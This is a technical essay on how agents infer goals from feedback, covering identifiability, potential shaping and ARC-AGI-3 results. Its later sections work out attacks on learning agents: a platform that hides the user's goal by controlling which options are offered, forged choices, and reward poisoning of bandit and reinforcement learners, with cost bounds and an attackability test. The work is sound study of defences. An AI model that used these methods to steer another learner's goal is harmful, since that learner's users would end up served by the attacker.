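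A persona with yes/no answers also differs greatly from a task goal, because it requires no planning and each answer shows the belief directly. When an agent plans, its behaviour may not reflect its belief, as happened with the booking agent after its first update. In an experiment closer to an ordinary task, Bigelow and colleagues scrambled the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and Llama-3.1-8B had to work out the new convention from labelled sentences about finance. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour, and the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. This is good evidence that a model's odds shift in this way when it picks up a pattern, but it does not establish that the model infers what someone must want from the choices it sees.

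### Games with no stated objective

ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether an agent can find a goal. The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 games for it, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and do not follow conventions such as green for "go". The official prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning. When the player meets the hidden condition, the next level begins. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, models see the board and the level number but never their score.

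The first level of each game is easy and shows the player how the game works, and later levels combine elements from earlier ones. The designers required that a program pressing random keys for up to a million steps fail every level after the first. They also had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

The score rewards finding the objective quickly. Each completed level is scored by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the agent used, then squaring the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human.

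Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to the maximum within 2026. The best model at launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and its results depended on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning from turn to turn. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) went further by letting models write and run code to simulate each game, but it used only the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

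| Model | What the harness provides | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | The model's own notes | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model's hidden reasoning, carried forward | Private | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Tools for writing and running code | Public | At least 98.68% on average |

GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% without code tools when its reasoning was preserved, so much of its shortfall in the standard harness probably came from losing track of that reasoning. It also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the newest scores as 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The table does not separate the harnesses, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is far closer to the score with preserved reasoning than to the standard one. Smaller, cheaper models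 still score far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, so a designer who builds an agent on a small model cannot assume that it will find an unstated goal.

The best models can therefore work out an objective that nobody has told them, at least in a small world with fixed rules. They also start with expectations, which act as a prior. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) compared published model runs with recordings of people thinking aloud as they played the public games. Depending on the set-up, the models correctly identified between 7% and 11% of a game's mechanisms before seeing them operate, compared with 4% for people. Some models recognised similarities to known puzzles such as peg solitaire.

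But the games do not test inverse planning in the strict sense. The agent does not see anyone make choices, so it has to infer the objective from the look of the board and from which positions end a level. The results show that models can find a hidden goal, but not that they do so by weighing how likely someone's choices would be under each possible goal.

Even a simulator that reproduces everything the agent has seen may not identify the game's objective, as Lehmann and colleagues point out. In an earlier round of experiments with Claude Opus 4.8, they compared several ways of maintaining the simulator. Repairing it automatically whenever a prediction failed produced simulators that matched the observed moves much more accurately than those built at the model's request. But automatic repair scored 83.07, while building on request scored 88.49.

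### Stating a rule without testing it

An agent can also reach a goal while misunderstanding why its actions worked. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that runs on a single graphics card. In one game, a door opens only when a key matches a picture on it, and stepping on a white plus sign turns the key. The model stepped on the plus, saw a flash and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the door, which opened because the key now matched.

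The door would have opened under either explanation, so its opening didn't favor either. Stepping on the plus again would have shown which was right. People turned the key a second time before going to the door in 9 of 18 recorded plays, though some may have had other reasons. The model did so in one play out of four. It later corrected itself, but only after reaching the door by relying on a rule it hadn't checked.

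To see how common this was, Aioanei and colleagues had AI agents read 50 plays in which the model had failed to finish a level, with access to the game's source code. The model stated a rule in all 50 plays. It fully tested the rule before relying on it in 11, partly tested it in 25, and didn't test it in 14. In 32 of the 50 plays, it carried on despite evidence against what it believed. These proportions are rough, because readers in a blind second reading of 32 plays found a test in 21, while the first reading had identified one in only 8 of them.

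The sample also contains only failures by one small model. Liu and colleagues looked at successful runs, mostly by stronger models with elaborate harnesses, and found that hypothesis testing was common. The models reached 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 of them. Neither study measures how often an ordinary agent tests hypotheses at work. Either way, an agent asked about its goal will often give a plausible answer, so an assessor should look through its record for an action that could have proved that answer wrong.

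Training a model to check more often does not necessarily help. Aioanei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 736 replies rewritten to include checks. Among replies that defined a rule, the share that compared it with the game record rose from 18% to 82%. But the typical reply also became more than three times as long, and under the same time limit the model completed 55 levels instead of 141. Every training example included a check, so the model had no examples to teach it when a check was worth the time.

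## Finding the goals that the feedback cannot tell apart

Feedback can be as uninformative about a goal as the opening door was about the plus sign in that puzzle game, in which case more feedback of the same kind does not help. A goal is identifiable if an agent could determine it from enough feedback. Otherwise, the agent is left with a set of compatible goals, which all give the feedback the same probability.

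Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a maze in which someone always takes the shortest path to a square x. They may value only x, or they may also value another square, y, less than x and pass through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Watching them for longer in the same maze would not show which is true, but moving the walls would. If they walk to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, the observer learns that they value y and roughly how much.

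A designer with a short list of possible goals can find the compatible ones by computing the likelihood of every possible piece of feedback under each goal and grouping the goals whose likelihoods always match. When the goal could be any reward function, the designer needs to know which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same.

### Changes to a goal that do not show in behaviour

Every action is optimal under a goal that gives everything the same reward. As Amin and Singh point out, no series of experiments can rule this goal out if the observer assumes only that people act optimally. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model can rule it out, because under that model a person with that goal would choose at random.

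Optimal behaviour also stays the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same number is added to every reward and all courses of action last equally long. Under those conditions, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same goal as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. When courses of action differ in length, adding a constant can change which is best. In the shop that cares about speed, the refund agent earned 9 by paying at once and 8 by checking first. Adding 2 to the reward for every action changes those totals to 11 and 12, because checking first takes two actions instead of one, so checking becomes the better policy. Amin and Singh regard the ambiguity from rescaling as superficial, but it matters when the observer does not know β. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices depend on β multiplied by the rewards, so that observer cannot tell strong preferences from careful choosing.

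Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It produces a new reward function R′ from the old one, R:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and γ is the discount factor. The potential, Φ, can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero where the task ends.

To see why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, follow any course of action through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds this to the total reward:

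[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and a final term that is zero if the task ends and shrinks to zero if the task continues forever with γ below 1. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, every course of action from that state gains or loses the same amount. Their ranking therefore stays the same, and so does the best policy. Boltzmann-rational behaviour also stays the same, because it depends only on the differences in value between actions.

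In the careful shop, γ is 1, opening the record earns −1, and paying afterwards earns 9. Let Φ be 5 in the state "checked" and 0 elsewhere. Opening the record now earns −1 + 5 = 4, and paying afterwards earns 9 − 5 = 4. The total is still 8, and paying at once still earns 0 on average. Someone watching the clerk cannot tell whether the shop penalizes or rewards opening a record.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping is safe in this way and that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the rewards can change the best policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975. Economists who infer preferences from behaviour separately found the corresponding limit on inference, which is that an observer can recover rewards for actions only up to potential shaping,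 however rich the data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit beyond tasks with finitely many states and actions, so a more detailed description of the world does not remove it.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

An agent does not always need to know the exact goal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test for when ambiguity about the reward function is harmless. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into feedback. A reward function R′ is compatible with the feedback if f(R′) = f(R), where R is the true reward function. The agent uses the reward function to compute some result g(R), such as the best policy.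 The ambiguity is harmless if g(R′) = g(R) for every compatible R′.

They then work out the compatible set for each common kind of data, assuming the data is unlimited. The table gives their main results, leaving out rewards for events that cannot happen or that nobody can reach.

| Feedback | How the compatible goals can differ |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, with every best action shown | In any way that keeps the same actions best |
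| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | By potential shaping, and in how they divide reward among the possible results of an action |
| The exact total reward of each whole episode | By shaping with a potential of zero at the start |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole episodes | By shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Not at all |
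| Error-free comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | By rescaling, and in some tasks by more |

Users who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their preferences than users who never do. An infallible user always picks the flight they prefer, which shows only how they rank the two. If a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 2 picks one flight 88% of the time, that flight is worth 1 more to them than the other, whereas 55% implies a difference of only 0.1. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact pattern of the mistakes.

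If the environment stays the same, most of these kinds of feedback are enough to find the best policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a user ranks a nonstop flight above a one-stop flight, and both above missing the trip. The agent cannot tell from this ranking whether to book a nonstop flight with a 20% chance of cancellation instead of the one-stop flight.

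The ambiguity becomes more serious when the environment changes. In the careful shop, 70% of requests are for the correct sum. Paying without checking earns 9 if the request is correct and −21 if it is wrong, for an average of 0. A perverse goal could reverse the signs, so that these payments earn −9 and 21. The average is still 0, so a clerk with this goal would behave exactly like one with the true goal. If fraud then rises and only 30% of requests are correct, paying without checking earns an average of −12 under the true goal and +12 under the perverse one. Checking first still earns 8 under both, so a clerk with the perverse goal would stop checking just as fraud became common.

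A sensible prior would make that goal very unlikely, but the clerk's behaviour is consistent with it. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose an action's effects differ between the old environment and the new one. Then, for any average reward we choose, some goal compatible with the feedback gives the action that reward in the new environment. The proof covers all feedback that could be computed from the long-run values of actions, including demonstrations, but it requires rewards to depend on an action's result, as they do for refunds.

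Human impatience can make the ambiguity harmful even without a change of environment. The results so far assume that each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, but people seem to discount the near future more steeply. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. The person values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home instead. Skalse and Abate prove that such behaviour is generally compatible with too many goals to determine the best policy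 for an agent that discounts by a constant factor. A designer who wants an agent to pursue a person's goals more patiently than the person does therefore needs evidence besides the person's behaviour.

### What a second environment adds

An observer needs a more exact reward function to predict what someone will do in new circumstances. Suppose an observer of the careful shop writes down the shaped goal as "4 for opening a record". If new software often fails to load records, an agent with that goal would earn 4 for each failed attempt and could keep trying forever.

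*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains how to narrow down the possible goals. It assumes entropy-regularised behaviour, meaning that the person gets a small bonus for varying their choices. This leads to a version of the Boltzmann formula in which the person also takes into account that their future choices will vary.

A single environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 rewards to find, but the policy contains only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four actions in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state, which play the role of the potential. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can choose these numbers arbitrarily and always find a reward function that fits the behaviour.

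Goals are hard to tell apart because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. A user might book a slow flight because they enjoy it, or because it earns points towards a free trip next year. A less patient user with the same tastes would be less inclined to book it if the points were the reason, but not if enjoyment were.

Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if adding a constant is the only change to the reward function that would leave behaviour the same in both. Observing behaviour in both environments then determines the reward function up to a constant, provided that the same goal and the same known degree of randomness produce the behaviour in both. The two environments can differ in their discount factors or in what actions do. In the example with 10 states, the condition gives 40 equations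 in 20 unknowns, so it usually holds if the actions have varied enough effects.

People with identical goals but different, known levels of patience are hard to find, so changing what actions do is usually more realistic. The two environments also need to differ substantially, because otherwise small errors in measuring behaviour become large errors in the inferred rewards.

The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two further possibilities. One is to find a policy known to have an average reward of zero in every state, which determines the reward function exactly. The other is to observe environments that differ enough for their transition matrices to be linearly independent. This guarantees that what the agent learned will carry over to new environments, even if the reward function is not fully identifiable.

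### Choosing environments as experiments

If a second environment helps, an agent should choose it carefully. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can decide what every action does. They assume optimal behaviour and rewards that depend only on the state. Their method finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. In each round, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in one or move to the other. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates.

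In every remaining state, the experimenter then offers the person a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Changing the odds until the person is indifferent shows where the state lies on the scale from worst to best. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 1% of the scale, about 27 environments would be enough.

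Experimenters can rarely control everything in practice, so Amin and Singh also tested an experimenter who could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picked the maze predicted to eliminate the most reward functions, whatever the observed person did there. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With only one maze, the lowest error was above 5.

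*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a teacher who knows the goal and chooses both the environments and the kind of feedback. In one small test with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible goals most, because each one implies that the person rejected many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can rank any two courses of action. Emergency stops were the least informative in both cases. In simple grid worlds, agents that learned from the teacher's chosen lessons lost no reward in ten unseen layouts, while agents given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback lost some.

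They also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment fails to rule out some wrong goals if another environment allows new kinds of comparisons. Their teacher uses this fact to reveal a goal, but someone who controls the environments could use it to hide one.

### An attack that uses only honest feedback

Suppose the booking agent considers a third goal, X (flying with airline X). The designer keeps the probability of C (cheap flights) at 0.90 and gives F (fast flights) 0.08 and X 0.02, so F is four times as likely as X. Airline X runs the booking site. Every menu on the site offers a cheap, slow flight with another airline and a fast, more expensive one with airline X. The user wants speed and keeps picking the fast flight.

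With β at 2, that choice has a probability of 0.881 under both F and X, and 0.119 under C. After three such choices, the probabilities are 0.02 for C, 0.78 for F and 0.20 for X. After 300 choices, the probability of C is close to zero, but F is still at 0.80 and X at 0.20. Although every choice was sincere and the agent's arithmetic was correct, the odds between F and X remain at 4 to 1, where the designer set them.

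This is harmless while the menus stay the same, because both goals lead to the same booking. Then a rival airline introduces a flight that is an hour faster than X's. The new flight is worth 1.2 under F and nothing under goal X, while X's flight is worth 1 under both. The agent values the rival's flight at 0.80 × 1.2 = 0.96 and X's at 1, so it books X's slower flight even though it thinks F is four times as likely as goal X.

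A designer can find this weakness in advance by scoring each flight on whether it is cheap, fast and operated by X. Goal F weights these features (0, 1, 0) and goal X weights them (0, 0, 1), so the goals differ by (0, 1, −1). On every menu so far, the fast flight differs from the cheap one by (−1, 1, 1). Multiplying these two differences position by position and adding the results gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so comparing the two flights cannot separate the goals. The same calculation works for any two goals that weight the same features, so a designer can run it on all the menus an agent is likely to see.

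It also shows which comparison would help. If the user chooses between a fast flight with a rival and a slow flight with X at the same price, the features differ by (0, 1, −1), and the result is 2 instead of 0. The table compares three possible menus.

| First option | Second option | Probability of picking the first under F | Under X | Odds of F against X multiplied by, if the user picks the first |
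|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with X | Cheap and slow, with a rival | 0.881 | 0.881 | 1 |
| Fast, with a rival | Fast, with X, same price | 0.500 | 0.119 | 4.19 |
| Fast, with a rival | Slow, with X, same price | 0.881 | 0.119 | 7.39 |

If the user picks the fast rival over the slow flight with X, the odds of F against X rise from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1. The agent would then value the faster new flight at 1.16 and book it. A user who wants speed still picks the wrong flight 12% of the time, so the comparison is worth repeating before an expensive decision.

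But if the agent can search only on the airline's site, the airline also controls which comparisons the agent can run. Amin and Singh note that an experimenter with a limited set of environments can do no better than try them all. If none of them distinguishes F from X, the odds stay at 4 to 1 whatever algorithm the agent uses. The agent needs a comparison that the airline cannot block, so it could search another site or ask the user, "Would you take a fast flight with a different airline?" This question works even though no such flight is on offer, but not if the agent can reach the user only through the airline's app.

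Controlling the menu is less powerful than forging feedback. It lets the airline prevent the agent from learning, but not reliably teach it something false. Suppose the user's goal is F. Each choice multiplies the odds of X against F by P(choice if X) ÷ P(choice if F). The average factor weights each possible choice by its probability under F, so the P(choice if F) terms cancel, leaving the sum of P(choice if X) over all the choices, which is 1. Whatever menus the airline picks, it cannot raise the odds of X against F on average, and the chance that they ever grow tenfold is at most one in ten.

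This limit holds only if the agent sees every choice and has the right model of how the user chooses. Suppose the site offers fast flights with X and with a rival at the same price, and the user picks between them at random. If the site reports only the purchases from X, each report multiplies the odds of X against F by 1.76. After four reports, X is 2.4 times as likely as F, although every reported purchase really happened. The limit can also fail if the agent is wrong about which other options the user had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic in some cases.

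The airline may need to control the menu only briefly if the agent commits to one goal early. An agent that settled on X would search only for X's flights and never see the comparison that could prove it wrong. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu et al., 2026) describes the same risk for a language-model agent that writes down the rules of a game as it plays. If every wall it has seen is in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit equally well, and acting on one rule may keep the agent from finding evidence against it. The paper proposes keeping several sets of rules, choosing one at random for each round of planning and checking all of them against what happens. An agent with a single set cleared all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, but no opponent controlled what it saw. A booking agent that sometimes planned as if F were certain would look for fast flights with other airlines. A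 choice between one of those and a slow flight with X would distinguish the two goals.

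## Working out how much false feedback moves the inferred goal

An attacker who can forge the user's choices can raise the odds of a goal the user does not have, which an airline that controls only the menu cannot do on average. The probability model gives the number of forgeries needed. In the earlier booking example, the agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to goal C (cheap flights) and 0.10 to goal F (fast flights). The user wants cheap flights, and the attacker wants the agent to infer F.

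### Counting the false signals

Each false signal multiplies the odds of F by its likelihood ratio, so F becomes the more probable goal once the number of identical false signals, n, satisfies

n > ln(prior odds against F) ÷ ln(likelihood ratio of one signal)

The prior odds against F are 9 to 1, and each forged choice of the fast flight multiplies the odds of F by 7.39. On a log scale, the attacker has to make up ln 9 = 2.20 to reach even odds, and each forgery adds ln 7.39 = 2. Since 2.20 / 2 = 1.10, one forgery is not quite enough and the attacker needs two. Together they raise the probability of F from 0.10 to 0.86, and the agent starts booking fast flights.

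Weaker signals cost the attacker more, as the table shows for feedback from the earlier examples.

| False signal | Odds of F multiplied by | Logarithm | Signals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the only fast flight over four cheap ones | 19.8 | 2.99 | 1 |
| Picks a fast flight over one cheap one | 7.39 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Cancels a cheap booking | 4.19 | 1.43 | 2 |
| Picks one of four fast flights over one cheap one | 2.75 | 1.01 | 3 |
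| "Either is fine" | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last row also covers compatible goals, so no number of forged purchases from airline X's menus will make the agent favour goal X over F. The number of forged choices needed grows with the logarithm of the prior, so making the prior a hundred times stronger raises that number only from two to four.

Honest feedback raises the number of forgeries needed much faster. A user who wants cheap flights picks the cheap one 88% of the time, so each honest choice lowers the log odds of F by 2 × (0.881 − 0.119) = 1.52 on average. After 20 honest choices, the attacker has to overcome log odds of 2.20 + 30.5 = 32.7, which takes 17 forgeries. If both kinds of feedback keep arriving, the attacker needs about 0.76 forgeries for every honest choice, or 43% of the total. With a smaller share, the agent eventually rejects F. The agent is therefore easiest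 to mislead at the start, or about any part of the goal on which the user seldom gives feedback.

### Changing the rewards instead

Most of the theory about the cost of such attacks concerns reward poisoning, in which the attacker usually wants the learner to adopt a particular policy, called the target policy. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, write the attack as an optimisation problem:

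minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, subject to: score of the target policy ≥ score of every other policy + ε

R is the true reward function, R̂ is the poisoned one, and both scores use R̂. The size of the change, ‖R̂ − R‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual rewards. The margin ε ensures that the target policy is the only best one. The attacker only has to compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in a single state.

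In the careful refund shop, the three rewards are 0 on average for paying at once, −1 for opening the record and 9 for paying afterwards. Suppose the attacker wants paying at once to earn 1 more than checking first. The smallest change that achieves this moves each reward by 3, to 3, −4 and 6, so that paying at once earns 3 and checking first earns 2. The size of this change is √(3² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 5.2, whereas an attacker who altered only one reward would have to move it by 9.

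However, the size of a change to the rewards is a poor measure of how far it moves the goal. The potential shaping described earlier changed the same shop's rewards to 0, 4 and 4. That change has a size of 7.1, which is larger than the attack's, but it leaves the best policy unchanged.

If the agent knows the margin and assumes that the attacker made the smallest possible change, it can work out that the true rewards must have the form 3 − t, −4 + t and 6 + t, where t is zero or more. The real values correspond to t = 3. Banihashem and colleagues prove the general version of this result and use it to train agents to resist poisoned rewards. The method resembles inverse planning applied to the attacker, since the agent infers which original rewards would have led someone with this aim to produce the rewards it sees.

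### Why a learner that keeps improving is cheap to mislead

An agent that learns on the job receives a new reward every round, and the attacker can alter each one. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to steer the agent to a target policy while altering few rewards. The attacker leaves the rewards for the target policy's actions alone and lowers the rewards for all other actions. A competent learner soon stops taking actions that look worse, and the attacker alters no rewards while the learner follows the target policy.

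A two-armed bandit shows how little false feedback an attacker can need to steer an agent. In each of 10,000 rounds, the agent picks one of two arms and sees only that arm's reward. The average reward is 0.7 for arm A and 0.5 for arm B. The agent uses UCB1, an algorithm from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002). UCB1 scores each arm by its average observed reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that arm more often, and picks the arm with the higher score. The attacker wants the agent to pick B, so they make A's average reward appear to be 0.1 and leave B's rewards unchanged.

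Auer and colleagues proved a limit on how often UCB1 picks an arm that looks worse than the best one by Δ. Over n rounds, the average number of picks is at most

8 ln n ÷ Δ² + 1 + π²/3

With n at 10,000 and Δ at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, the first term is about 460 and the rest adds about 4. The attacker removes 0.6 of reward on average each time the agent picks A, or at most about 280 in total. The agent picks B in the other 9,500 or so rounds and loses 0.2 each time, or about 1,900 in total. Extending the attack to a million rounds would raise the limit on the reward removed only to about 420, because that limit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

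These figures are upper limits, so the attacker may need less false feedback. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a bound for UCB1 with 6 in place of 8, which lowers the attacker's limit from 280 to 210.

Making B look better would take far more false feedback. If the attacker left A alone and made B appear to give a reward of 0.9, they would have to add 0.4 in every round where the agent picked B, which is at least 8,150 rounds. The added reward would total about 3,300 and would keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

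The attacker in this example knows the average reward of both arms, but Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker can instead estimate the averages as the rewards arrive. The total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In one simulation, the learner picked the attacker's arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds. For the family of algorithms that includes UCB1, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives an attack that needs even less total change, along with a proof that no attack could succeed with much less.

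Rakhsha and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with many states, where the attacker knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. They assume that a series of learners tackles the same task. The attacker gives the first learners random rewards, which makes them explore everything, and uses what it observes to choose false rewards for the rest. This takes not much more tampering than an attacker who knew everything from the start would need, so keeping the learning algorithm secret is weak protection.

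### Limits on what the attacker can change

The attackers so far could alter each reward by as much as they liked. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when there is a limit on each change. Their learner uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of every action in every state. They found two thresholds for the limit:

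- **The learner is safe** if the limit is below (1 − γ) × gap ÷ 2. The gap is the smallest difference in long-run value between the best and second-best actions in any state, and γ is the discount factor.
- **The attack can succeed** if the limit is above (1 + γ) × shortfall ÷ 2. The shortfall is the largest amount by which the attacker's chosen action falls below the best alternative in a state the attacker cares about.

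In the bandit, nothing the agent does affects later rounds, so γ is 0 and both thresholds are 0.1. An attacker who can change each reward by 0.1 can make both arms appear to pay 0.6, and with any larger limit can make B appear to pay more than A. If γ were 0.9 and the gap and shortfall were still 0.2, the thresholds would be 0.01 and 0.19. The safe range shrinks because small changes at every step add up to a large change in long-run value. For limits between 0.01 and 0.19, the thresholds do not determine the outcome.

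Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. This helps if there is a fixed limit on the size of the attacker's changes, but multiplying every reward by ten doesn't help if the attacker can make changes ten times as large.

They also found that an attack that follows a fixed rule may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. If the attack adapts to the learner's current estimates, the number of steps can grow only polynomially, provided that the attacker cares about few states and can make larger changes. An attacker who can read an agent's estimates as they change therefore has a considerable advantage.

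Other attackers can add false records but cannot alter genuine ones. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, studied a bandit learner that starts with a log of past ratings. The attacker adds fake ratings to the log before the learner starts and cannot interfere afterwards. Each fake rating must fall within the normal scale. They measure the size of the attack by the number of fake ratings, which is similar to counting false signals in goal inference. As an everyday parallel, they cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews.

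If the true reward of the attacker's chosen option is clearly above the bottom of the scale, the number of fake ratings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If it is close to the bottom, giving the alternatives low ratings is not enough, because their ratings cannot go much lower than the chosen option's own. The attacker then has to give the chosen option high ratings too, and the attack that needs the fewest fake ratings uses about two-thirds of them for this. Genuine ratings gradually dilute the fake high ones, so a longer run needs more of them. With two options and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula of Zeng and colleagues gives roughly 2,400 fake ratings for 10,000 rounds (24% of the rounds) and 59,000 for a million (6%).

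### A test for whether a cheap attack exists

In some environments, no attack can succeed with only a small amount of false feedback. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a linear Markov decision process is one of them. In a linear Markov decision process, each action in each state has a list of features. The action's reward is a weighted sum of those features, and so is its probability of leading to each next state.

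An environment is attackable for a given target policy if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the average amount of tampering per episode also shrinks towards zero. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero as it learns.

The test is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably. It looks for false reward weights that make the margin ε as large as possible under three constraints:

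1. In every state that the target policy visits, the target action has a long-run value at least ε higher than any other action.
2. In those states, the false reward for the target action equals the true reward.
3. The weights stay within the size that the model allows for real rewards.

The first constraint makes the target policy look best, the second ensures that the attacker doesn't need to alter feedback while the learner follows that policy, and the third rules out unreasonably large rewards. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is positive.

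If the largest ε is positive, the attacker can use the false weights to set the reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy. The learner then sees a consistent world in which every departure adds at least ε to its loss. Its total loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the number of departures does too. The attacker needs only a limited amount of false feedback for each departure, so the total amount stays small.

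The proof of the other direction is by contradiction. Suppose an attack succeeds while altering little of the feedback. The learner then almost always follows the target policy, so it sees the true rewards for the target actions many times. The attack alters too little to outweigh them, so the learner's estimates for those actions are nearly right. For the learner to keep choosing them, its estimates for all other actions must be no higher. But these estimates would then give weights that satisfy the constraints with ε at zero or above, which is impossible if the largest ε is negative. If the largest ε is exactly zero, the attacker can at best create a tie, which does not force the learner to choose the target.

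Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove this second direction for one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, which has no special defences. A different learner might still be vulnerable in the same environment. An attacker who can alter a constant share of the rewards might also succeed, since the theorem rules out only attacks in which that share shrinks towards zero as training continues.

### Options that no reward can make the best

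Shared features make this resistance possible. Suppose the booking agent describes flights by how cheap and how fast they are. A cheap, slow flight has features (1, 0), an expensive, fast one has (0, 1), and a middling one has (0.5, 0.5). If a goal gives cheapness a weight of c and speed a weight of f, the three flights are worth c, f and (c + f)/2. The middling flight is always worth the average of the other two, which cannot be higher than both, so no choice of weights makes it the sole best option. The largest ε is therefore zero, and an attack that uses little false feedback cannot force the agent to book the middling flight.

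Wang, Xu and Wang had already developed the test for single-step choices in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021). In their example, three options have features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true weights are (1, 1). The attacker wants the learner to choose the first option, which is worth 1. A learner that keeps choosing it will learn that the second weight is 1. The values of the other two options then add up to 4 whatever the first weight is, so at least one of them is worth 2 or more and looks better than the first.

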